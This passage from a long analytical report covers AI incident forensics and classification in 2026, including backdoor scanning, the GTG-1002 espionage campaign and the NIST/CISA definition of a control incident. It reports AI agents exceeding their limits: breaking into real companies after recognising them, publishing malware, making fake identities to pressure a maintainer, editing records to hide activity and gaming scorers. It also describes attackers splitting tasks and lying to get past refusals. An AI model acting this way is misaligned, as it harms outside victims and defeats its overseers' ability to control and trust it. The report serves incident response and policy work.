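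Many operators do not have this record. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026), who heads the AWS team that helps customers with security incidents, says customers typically lack evidence such as logs of prompts and answers, the history of model versions, records of access to training data and traces of an agent's decisions. He warns that evidence nobody collected before the incident "does not exist". He also wants companies to keep logs for at least as long as they usually take to notice an incident. The malicious code in Amazon's agent was in circulation for about a day before the company removed it, but a backdoor could lie dormant for months.

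The log of the agent's actions shows what happened, in what order and under which credentials, and operators need it to repair the damage. It often does not show the origin of the incident, as in the power grid example. The log can also be lost or falsified. The Amazon instruction would have kept its log on the computer it was erasing, and some agents in the Hugging Face case faked steps in their transcripts. An operator can reduce this risk by sending the log to a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

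Logs from one incident may also be split among several companies. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* mentions fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles NIST identified in March 2026. A gap between two companies' logs is weak evidence that nothing happened in it.

### How well backdoor tests work

If the surrounding records show nothing wrong, investigators may suspect the model itself. A backdoor is hard to find by testing because the tester does not know the trigger and there are too many possible phrases to try. Researchers therefore look for side effects of planting the backdoor.

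The best published figures from 2026 come from *The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, which describes a scanner for backdoored models. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, so the scanner coaxes a model into repeating fragments of its training data and tests whether any fragment acts as a trigger. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The team tested it on backdoors planted in its own copies of open-weight models. Where the backdoor made the model give one fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41, or 88 per cent. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

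Thirteen clean models is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one in five would still clear all 13 about one time in eighteen. The misses matter more for an investigation. Suppose other evidence has led investigators to think a backdoor is as likely as not. If a scanner that misses 12 per cent of backdoors and never raises a false alarm then finds nothing, the chance of a backdoor falls from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent (0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.5) ≈ 0.11). This is useful evidence, but few people would consider it enough on its own to restart an agent that controls a power grid.

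The 12 per cent is probably optimistic as well. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, and these were the kind the scanner handles best, which produce a fixed response. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code, or choose slightly worse actions, has no single response to look for. An adversary who has read the paper can also try to plant a backdoor that the scanner misses. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an operator who rents access to a model cannot use it.

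An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and gave four teams three days to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Four teams are far too few for a success rate, and a concealed aim should be easier to find than a backdoor because it affects behaviour without any trigger. But the result agrees with the rest of the evidence that a developer can investigate its own model much better than the operator or the police can.

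### Running it again

The most direct test of cause is to repeat the incident in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspect input. In the grid example, investigators could run the agent 50 times with the suspicious maintenance ticket and 50 times without it. If the agent disconnects substations in 30 runs with the ticket and in none without it, the ticket almost certainly caused the blackout. If it disconnects them equally often with and without the ticket, the ticket is irrelevant, and investigators should look at the agent's instructions or the model. This method can only test inputs that investigators already suspect.

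If nothing happens in either set, investigators learn very little. An agent that goes wrong once in a thousand nights has only about a 5 per cent chance of doing so in 50 runs, but a company that runs it every night on many sites will see it happen. So a harmless rerun does not rule out misbehaviour by the agent, and it does not point to an adversary.

Reruns differ from the original partly because models usually choose each word with some randomness, and in a long task one different word early on can lead to different commands later. Turning the randomness off does not always help. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which one model received the same request 1,000 times with the randomness off and gave 80 different answers. The paper traces the variation to the way servers process requests in groups, whose size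 depends on how busy the server is. The group size changes the order of the arithmetic, which produces small rounding differences. After the software was rewritten to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. Developers could therefore make reruns far more faithful, though slower, but an operator who buys access cannot do this.

Investigators cannot restore the conditions in which the agent was working, and can imitate them only from saved copies. By the time they try, somebody may have closed the ticket, the developer may have updated the model, and the customer may have restored the database, as Lemkin did.

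NIST held a workshop on this and related problems on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants, and published the findings on 2 November in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants reported the same difficulty in reproducing incidents. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, they also found that ordinary monitoring of networks and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. They wanted records of the model's reasoning and execution steps, and better ways to preserve evidence. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, likewise says that root causes are hard to find because incidents are hard to reproduce and models are opaque. It adds that many AI incidents are first noticed as ordinary cybersecurity incidents and are linked to the AI only after later analysis. By then, responders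 may have wiped and rebuilt the machines, erasing what they would need to reproduce the incident.

Brennen wants operators to write procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents before they need them. Operators will need their suppliers' help, because model developers, resellers and cloud providers may hold the records. Workshop participants therefore asked for contracts that oblige suppliers to report incidents and hand over evidence. They also recognised the drawbacks of keeping everything, since prompts, answers and tool records can contain trade secrets or patients' details. MeriTalk reports that NIST has set no deadlines for the guidance it plans. Until that guidance appears, each operator has to decide how long to keep such material. An operator that deletes it after a week to protect its customers may be unable to tell, a month later, whether somebody attacked it.

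## Mixed origins: a state espionage campaign and a series of misconfigured tests

The Amazon and Replit incidents each had one main origin, which investigators could identify once they had the right records. Other incidents are hard to label even when the records are nearly complete. In September 2025, a group of spies had an AI do most of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. In 2026, AI models broke into real companies during tests because the test machines had live internet access by mistake.

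### GTG-1002: people gave the orders and an AI did the work

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. In November it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing the activity to a group it named GTG-1002 and described as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

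The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target, and the framework split the operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Each job also looked harmless on its own.

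Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours exploring a target, finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it. A person then spent two to ten minutes reading the results and approving the break-in. People also approved the use of stolen credentials on further systems and made the final choice of which data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

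The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, based on request volumes and patterns of activity, and outsiders cannot check it. People chose the victims, ordered the work and could have stopped it at each approval, so this was an attack, and it would have been one even if Claude had done 99 per cent of the work. Anthropic could be confident about this because it had the operators' prompts, which the victims did not have.

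The public evidence that a state was behind the campaign is much thinner. Anthropic has "high confidence" in that judgement but does not explain how it reached it. It describes a well-resourced and professionally coordinated group that chose targets of intelligence value and seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards. This fits a state, but it could also fit a contractor or a criminal group that sells access. The report gives no network addresses or links to earlier operations that an outsider could check. The group's tools offered few clues because most were open-source. Anthropic may well hold account records that settle the question. The lack of public evidence hardly affects the first day's response, but a minister would need more before publicly accusing Beijing.

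Claude also made mistakes during the campaign, sometimes telling its operators that it had obtained credentials that didn't work, or presenting public information as a discovery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also invented content, though nobody had directed them there.

### Why machine speed is weak evidence

Claude made thousands of requests at the peak of the campaign, often several per second. (Anthropic first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day.) The company argued that this pace proved the use of an autonomous model. That inference is fair if "autonomous" means that no person carried out the individual steps, but a person could still have ordered them.

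By the autumn of 2026, attackers were routinely using AI to carry out their orders at machine speed. In an alert of 30 November, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of ready-made software that uses AI agents to automate stages of an intrusion. CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving such frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It gave no count, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, 2026). The alert refers to "cyber threat actors", a broader term than "criminals". Microsoft has observed several Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, the best-known framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean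 Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

With ARTEX, an attacker chooses which systems to target. A model divides the task into objectives that the software can verify, "planner" and "worker" agents pursue them, and another agent reports back with instructions for repeating the attack. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes it as needing minimal human interaction once someone has set the objective. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. The human decision that makes such an incident an attack may therefore be recorded only on the attacker's console, where the victim cannot see it. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer has the prompts either, so investigators lack the kind of evidence that Anthropic had against GTG-1002.

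CISA says these frameworks add speed and scale but leave attackers' techniques unchanged, and it advises organisations to watch for high-volume bursts of activity. That is sound advice for detecting an intrusion, but OpenAI's agents also produced a burst when they broke into Hugging Face.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much weaker machine speed has become as evidence that an agent strayed on its own. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that somebody directed the agent and that it strayed, and assumes that stray agents always work at machine speed. If one in twenty directed intrusions is that fast, seeing such speed raises the probability of a stray agent from 50 to about 95 per cent (1 / (1 + 0.05) ≈ 0.95). If four in five are, it raises the probability only to about 56 per cent (1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.56).

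Assuming even odds between an attack and a stray agent probably overstates the chance of a stray agent. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, of agents taking unauthorised actions. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. By early November, according to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles exposed to the internet, and one console can run several intrusions at once. Neither figure is a count of intrusions. Some consoles may belong to legitimate testers, and developers cannot disclose incidents they have not noticed. Still, attackers were so numerous that a company that suffered a fast break-in at the end of 2026 had good reason to presume an attack. That presumption should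 weaken if stray agents become more common.

Pauses may be a slightly better clue than speed. GTG-1002's framework waited for a person before each escalation, so a victim's log might show a gap of a few minutes before the break-in and another before the theft of data. But an ARTEX operator need not approve any steps, so a log without gaps doesn't rule out a human operator. Pauses can also have other causes, as when many agents halted for unexplained reasons during the Hugging Face breach.

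The speed of an intrusion does affect how quickly defenders must act. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. A company can disconnect a machine before determining who is behind the intrusion.

### Real companies in a simulated exercise

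After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked whether its own models had ever reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, groups the six runs into three incidents, each with a different model. All six runs took place in tests involving Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models. As in ExploitGym, the models had to retrieve a flag.

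Human error gave the models internet access. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed. They had not checked every route to the internet beforehand and did not monitor the runs as they happened. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

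In the most damaging incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

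Claude Mythos 5 found a document in its test environment telling new employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and at first thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before it found a free email provider. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because its systems showed the year 2026. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans such packages, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure.

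The third model, an internal research version, could not reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into one company's application but stopped on its own when it found that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise.

Google confirmed a similar case on 18 September. Its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test by Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). In one run Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in two others it used credentials it had found in public code repositories. Irregular blamed human error for the overlap between the name of the test's fictional company and a real domain, and said some test environments had internet access unintentionally. Google says Gemini stopped once it determined that the companies were real, and that the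 incidents caused no damage.

The same testing faults affected other developers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website in one of Irregular's tests, again because a fictional name matched a real domain. Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that Irregular linked the Gemini breaches to the issues behind incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meta's case is the least documented of the four, and press coverage of the Gemini breaches mentions it but does not describe what Meta's model did.

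### Where human error ends and the agent's choice begins

It is reasonable to draw the line between accident and autonomous misbehaviour at the moment the model received evidence that the target was real. Until then, Claude was acting on a false briefing, and a human hacker with the same briefing might have done the same. After that, its actions were its own choice. Investigators can find that moment only if they have the model's reasoning, which is an imperfect record, as the previous section explained.

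Faced with the same kind of fault, Opus 4.7 carried on, while Gemini and Anthropic's research model stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and that even its research model went further than the company would have liked. But the difference is large enough to show that a bad setup does not explain everything an agent does.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model) and says it saw no model pursue a goal of its own. Google also rejects the word "misalignment". Both companies are judging their own products. Their judgement seems fair for the models that stopped, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had recognised as real. Nobody at Anthropic wanted that attack, and a model can misbehave autonomously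 without having a goal of its own. Anthropic has also said that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the activity. In Google's case, Irregular told the developers concerned only in late July, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Mitiga's co-founder notes that companies typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days, so a victim may have deleted the evidence by the time it hears from the developer. He advises victims to treat and report such an event as an intrusion, which is sensible because they cannot tell the two apart.

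### 122 runs at the UK institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that some of the institute's test agents took actions against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July 2026. The institute had run two simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It had deliberately switched on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

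The institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 per cent). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, a rate of one in 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one connected line of activity.

In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent's use of Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic, set off an alarm on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an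 hour. The institute found no evidence of harm.

Some of the prompts were faulty and led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its scope. The institute does not think this fully explains the misbehaviour, because the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly. No one had told the agents not to use the internet to deceive people. But according to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, so they had written, though incomplete, limits.

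The institute is unsure how well the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. Editing the record after a challenge suggests that the agent took the objection seriously, but it might have done the same if it believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

### Trigger, enabling error, agent's choice

Each of these cases is clearer when split into a trigger, an enabling error and the agent's choice. The trigger is the event that started the action. An enabling error is a human mistake or failed safeguard that let the action reach its victim. The agent's choice is whatever the agent did that its instructions did not require.

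| Case | Trigger | Enabling error | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Operators chose a target and started the framework | Safeguards missed the false cover story at first | Technical steps between approvals |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Order to break into a fictional company | Open internet; the company's name matched a real domain | Continued after identifying the target as real |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Order to retrieve a flag | Open internet | Published malware after dismissing a correct suspicion |
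| Anthropic, research model | Order to retrieve a flag | Open internet | Looked for other targets; stopped on finding that its victim was real |
| Google, Gemini | Order to retrieve data from a fictional company | Open internet; the company's name matched a real domain | Guessed passwords and used found credentials; stopped on finding that the companies were real |
| UK institute, ten runs | Order to break into a simulated network | Some misleading prompts; no live monitoring | Took unsanctioned actions online, including attempts to deceive real people |

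In every test, the trigger was a legitimate order to attack something. This makes it awkward to judge whether the agent's action was uninstructed, as the US definition of October 2026 requires.

Almost every incident involves some human error, so the term "compound origin" is useful only if it has a limit. An error should count as a second origin if it shaped what the agent did, but not if it merely made the action possible. By this test, GTG-1002 is an attack. The Gemini breaches and the one by Anthropic's research model are accidents, because a false belief led the models to their victims and they stopped once they had corrected it. The Opus 4.7 breach is compound, because it began as an accident and became autonomous misbehaviour when the model recognised the target and continued. The UK runs are autonomous misbehaviour, because the misleading prompts account for only some of them. Mythos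 5's package is the hardest to classify. The false briefing clearly influenced what the model did, but so did the model's readiness to explain away evidence against the briefing. "Compound" is probably the fairest label, though a reader of the full transcript might reasonably disagree.

A compound incident can also begin as an attack. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that people who use agents for hacking may lose control of them. The incident would become autonomous misbehaviour once an agent went beyond the targets its operators had given it. The police might then arrest the operators without stopping the agent.

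### Three rules for choosing one label

People who fill in forms or compile statistics often need a single word to classify an incident. The OECD runs a monitor that labels AI incidents automatically. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes the three Anthropic incidents to a "malfunction" caused by misconfigured test environments. The entry is AI-generated and does not represent the OECD's official view. The label is defensible, but it leaves out what Opus 4.7 did after recognising that its target was real.

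One rule is to classify an incident by its first cause. This works for GTG-1002, which began when a person selected a victim. In the Irregular tests, the first cause was a human mistake, so all of them count as accidents, and the model that carried on gets the same label as the models that stopped. The classification also depends on where an investigator starts the story. The story of the Hugging Face breach could start with the impossible tasks or with OpenAI's decision to switch off its filters. The story of the UK institute's incident could start with its decision to allow internet access, which was neither an attack nor a fault. The rule also fails for ordinary crime. If a thief gets in through a setting that an administrator got wrong a year ago, the first cause is the administrator's error, so the break-in counts as an accident.

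Another rule is to choose the cause whose removal would have prevented the harm. Lawyers use a similar test, and the rule is useful for deciding what to fix, but several causes often meet it. Closing the internet connection would have prevented the Opus 4.7 breach, and so would giving the fictional company a different name. In the GTG-1002 case, much of the harm would have been prevented if Claude had refused, so under this rule the deceived model is a cause as well as the spies.

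The test can also find no cause at all. In the power grid example, suppose that a hidden instruction and a wrong unit would each have led the agent to disconnect the same substations on its own. The region would still have lost power if either one were removed, so neither passes the test. The test also requires investigators to know what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but confirming this would take many reruns. Checking matters because removing the faulty prompts in the UK runs would not have prevented all the misbehaviour.

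The remaining rule is to choose the cause that is still active, which is what responders need to know in the first hours. It correctly classifies GTG-1002 as an attack, since after Anthropic's bans the operators could open new accounts and other teams may still have had access to the victims. The rule works badly for harm discovered late. In July, Anthropic found breaches dating back as far as April. By then the models' runs were over and only the open connection remained, so the rule would classify the incidents as accidents, whatever the models had done. A backdoor that had not yet been triggered would also look inactive.

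The answer can also change within days. One agent in the UK tests left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Stopping the first agent would not have ended the incident, because other agents were still following what it had left behind. Under the still-active rule, the cause would then be the files and accounts left by an agent that was no longer running.

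Responders can decide what to shut down based on whichever cause is still active, but nobody should copy that label into the final record. The inquiry should list every cause whose removal would have prevented the harm, and record the trigger, the enabling error and the agent's choice separately. If a statute or form requires a single label, whoever chooses it should at least record the rule they used.

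## The US definition of a control incident, October 2026

In July 2026, agents in ten of the UK institute's test runs did things that nobody had told them to do. The US government had no separate category for such behaviour at the time. NIST had proposed two categories of AI incident at its workshop on 14 May, but neither fitted this behaviour well. A joint document added a separate category on 16 October.

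### Two categories in May

Raunak and Cihon defined the first category, attacks on AI, as events that unlawfully jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of the systems and information connected with it. Their examples include prompt injection, poisoned training data and model theft. They suggested that NIST might limit the second category, harm from misuse or malfunction, to national security and public safety.

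OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to fool a test's scorer, so the incident would have gone into the second category as "reward hacking", the usual term for gaming a score. The slides list reward hacking as a malfunction, alongside models that flatter their users. That is technically fair, but flattery doesn't require a company to stop every copy of a model within the hour, as a break-in might. The second category also requires harm, so the forbidden messages that OpenAI's agents were exchanging weeks before they attacked anyone might not have counted.

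Others had long treated such behaviour as a kind of mishap. In-Q-Tel (2026) showed the same workshop a scheme from its 2021 white paper that divides AI failures into intentional ones, such as backdoors, and unintentional ones, which include "unauthorized decisions" and user error. According to TechTarget, guidance on adopting agents issued that spring by CISA, the NSA and agencies from four other countries named "behavioral misalignment" as a concern. Officials therefore knew about the risk, but they had no category for such behaviour when it occurred.

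*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes like the summer's may have occurred. This is a guess about undetected incidents, but it helps explain why the October document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. CISA said it was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

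### The definition, clause by clause

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions". The actions must also compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. Such an incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

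The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant". They list severity scores as a subject for future work and ask organisations to set their own criteria. The threshold an organisation chooses can greatly affect how many incidents it reports. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collects cases of AI products acting against their users' intentions and scores each for severity. In its latest analysis, 6.1 per cent of the incidents scored seven or more, according to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*. A company that set its threshold at seven would report about one in sixteen of the incidents reported by a company with no threshold.

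"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed the agent to take the action. This clause separates control incidents from attacks, but it separates them less well from accidents because it does not depend on what the agent believed. On paper, the category is therefore wider than autonomous misbehaviour. An agent that misreads a diagram and switches off the wrong machine has taken an action that nobody directed and that lies outside its task. Gemini's breaches of three real companies were accidents, but the agencies would probably count them as control incidents, since their examples include agents that exploit a misconfiguration "introduced by human error".

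Explicit limits are written rules and technical barriers. Implicit limits are those the operator clearly expected the agent to follow but didn't spell out. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that an agent's account can have permission to use a tool even though its task does not justify every use of it. For example, a purchasing agent may be free to compare offers but not to place an order. The word "implicit" is necessary because nobody can list everything an agent must not do. It also invites disputes, because after harm occurs the operator has a strong incentive to claim that an implicit limit existed. A workable test might be whether the operator would have refused if the agent had asked first.

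A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. An example would be a test machine with live internet access that no agent used. The forbidden internet access that OpenAI noticed in late May 2026 was more than a near-miss if it was significant, because the agents had broken a limit. The Eurasia Review contributor wants near-miss reports to follow a common format that records the agent's assignment, the boundary, the evidence, the containment and the effects. This seems a good idea, partly because most of those facts are available before anyone knows the cause.

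In a footnote, the agencies compare a control incident with a cybersecurity incident, which US law already defines. A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which may be any information or information system. One event can fit both definitions, as the Hugging Face breach did. Some control incidents involve no hacking, and the agencies mention agents that move machinery, contact outsiders or make payments without authorisation. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar.

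Without the word "uninstructed", the contrast between source and target is not enough to sort incidents by origin. Nelson's slides for the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), mention AI that helps an attacker deceive people with better phishing messages. That AI is a source of harm, but it is doing what somebody told it to do.

### Hard cases

Prompt injection is easy to classify in principle. If the grid agent disconnected eleven substations because of a hidden instruction in a maintenance ticket, an adversary directed it, and the agencies regard the action as instructed. However, they say only that they would not treat such an action as the "primary cause" of a control incident, so the definition could still cover cases where an injection played a minor part. Mitiga's co-founder, writing in TechRadar, calls the exclusion a blind spot because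 a company whose agent obeys an injected order falls outside the definition. He is right that such companies need guidance too, but including their cases would put attacks and autonomous misbehaviour back in one category.

The agencies treat an "intentionally backdoored" model in the same way. The word "instructed" fits this case loosely, because nobody has to give the agent an instruction at the time of the incident. An adversary planted the behaviour months earlier, and an innocent user may set it off by typing the trigger phrase by chance. The classification still seems right, because the adversary caused the behaviour. It does not cover a harmful habit that a model picked up in training without anyone intending it.

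Vague orders are harder to classify. A software developer in Melbourne was fourth on the waiting list for a gym class and asked his AI agent whether it could move him up. According to ITWeb, the agent had already done so by cancelling the booking of the person in first place, and could not undo it. The gym's software never checked whose booking the agent was cancelling. The man had not ordered the cancellation and would probably have refused if the agent had asked him, so the agent broke an implicit limit. The gym's own rules are irrelevant because the definition covers only limits that the operator imposed. But one lost place in a morning class is hardly "significant".

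PocketOS, which supplies software to car businesses, had a more serious case in May. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that the company's agent encountered mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted an entire production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without approval. The Replit case is clear because Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing. At PocketOS the limit was only implicit, and a lawyer for the agent's developer would argue that the company had authorised deletions. But permission to run deletion commands is not an instruction to delete everything, so this is better classed as a control incident that a human error made possible.

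An agent may also do more than its attacker asked. Suppose a hidden instruction tells it to copy one customer's file, but the file is locked, so the agent creates an administrator account and switches off the alarms. Under the agencies' main text, these two actions are uninstructed because no adversary directed the agent to take them. Under their footnote, which counts actions "resulting from" an injection as instructed, both are instructed because the agent would not have taken them without the injection. The main text is more useful to responders, because deleting the hidden instruction might not stop what the agent began by itself.

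When criminals run their own agents, as they do with ARTEX, they are the operator. If their agent goes beyond the targets they gave it, it has broken the operator's limits. On a literal reading of the definition, this is a control incident, although the criminals are unlikely to report it.

The last case is an incident whose cause nobody knows yet. To call it a control incident, investigators must establish that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident does not require this, because it covers events that jeopardise information or an information system "without lawful authority", whoever or whatever caused them. Hugging Face could therefore tell at once that it had a cybersecurity incident, but nobody could tell that it was also a control incident until OpenAI matched the stolen credentials on 20 July, nine days after the agents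 got into Hugging Face's servers.

### Whether the category is usable in time

The main objection to the new category is that when responders have to act, they usually do not know who, if anyone, instructed the agent. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, reports a version of this objection from one of the company's specialists. He argues that the agent's intent is often unknown when an incident occurs, while the investigator has an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. In the log, an agent that an adversary has tricked looks like a hijacked account working faster than usual. BeyondTrust sells identity security, so its specialist naturally wants investigators to ask first whose credentials the agent used. He is still right about the difficulty, because the dispatcher who finds eleven valid commands in the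 log at ten past two cannot tell from them whether the incident meets the definition.

Defenders of the category can answer that reports may be provisional, so a company could report a suspected control incident on the first day and correct the label later. This would also address a concern of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers. Its slides for the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. A short deadline does much less damage if the first report may be incomplete.

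The answer is good for records and statistics but does little for the people handling the emergency. The Forum distinguishes reporting, which means notifying an authority after the event, from response, which means containing the incident as it happens, and warns that a duty to report is no substitute for an ability to respond. An office in Washington learns from a provisional report that the label may change, but the grid company must still decide by three in the morning whether to let the developer's engineers log in.

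Provisional labels may also be biased towards attacks. A developer that reports a suspected control incident is admitting that its product may have acted on its own, and lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the new definition to influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and the evidence that parties must disclose in lawsuits. The developer may therefore be more comfortable suspecting an unknown hacker at first. Reporting rules add to the bias, because the law may require a report of a cybersecurity incident, while reporting a control incident is always optional. Companies would have to correct their labels later to undo this bias.

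The objection is much weaker in the setting the agencies mainly had in mind, where a developer tests its own agent. The developer knows what it told the agent to do, has the transcripts, and can usually rule out a stranger's hidden instruction fairly quickly. Delays in that setting have come mostly from failing to notice incidents. Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's breaches, according to TechRadar, and the difficulty was not in deciding what to call them. Agents at work in ordinary companies read emails, tickets and web pages that anyone may have written, so ruling out an adversary can take weeks. For those agents, the objection is a nearly decisive reason not to use the category in the first hours.

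One remedy is to split the definition. Responders can often see on the first night that an agent took a significant action and that the action broke a limit. A report could state those two facts and leave open whether somebody instructed the agent. Other operators of the same model would then get a warning before anyone has to settle on an explanation. The agencies have no term for a suspected control incident, and adding one would take little effort.

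### Practices that bear on classification

Some of the ten practices would make it easier to judge an incident later. The agencies ask organisations to keep the model's weights, the test environment and tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning. They also ask for a record of the actions that safeguards rejected. These records are easy to discard, but they may show what an agent was trying to achieve before it got past the safeguards, or that it was repeatedly trying to carry out somebody's order.

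People should verify the key facts, and models from outside the suspect model's family should cross-check them. This advice would have changed OpenAI's investigation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the transcript reading, including transcripts of its own copies. The advice may be hard to follow at scale. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

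Organisations should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used those systems to reach others, and give those parties' responders the timelines and transcripts. In July this would have given Hugging Face the agents' reasoning, which was not in its own log. The agencies also want each organisation to have a channel through which outsiders can report a suspected control incident. This may matter more, because a developer can notify others only if it knows that it is responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had found the network name of OpenAI's package server by the time the two companies matched their evidence, so a well-known channel might have saved a day or two.

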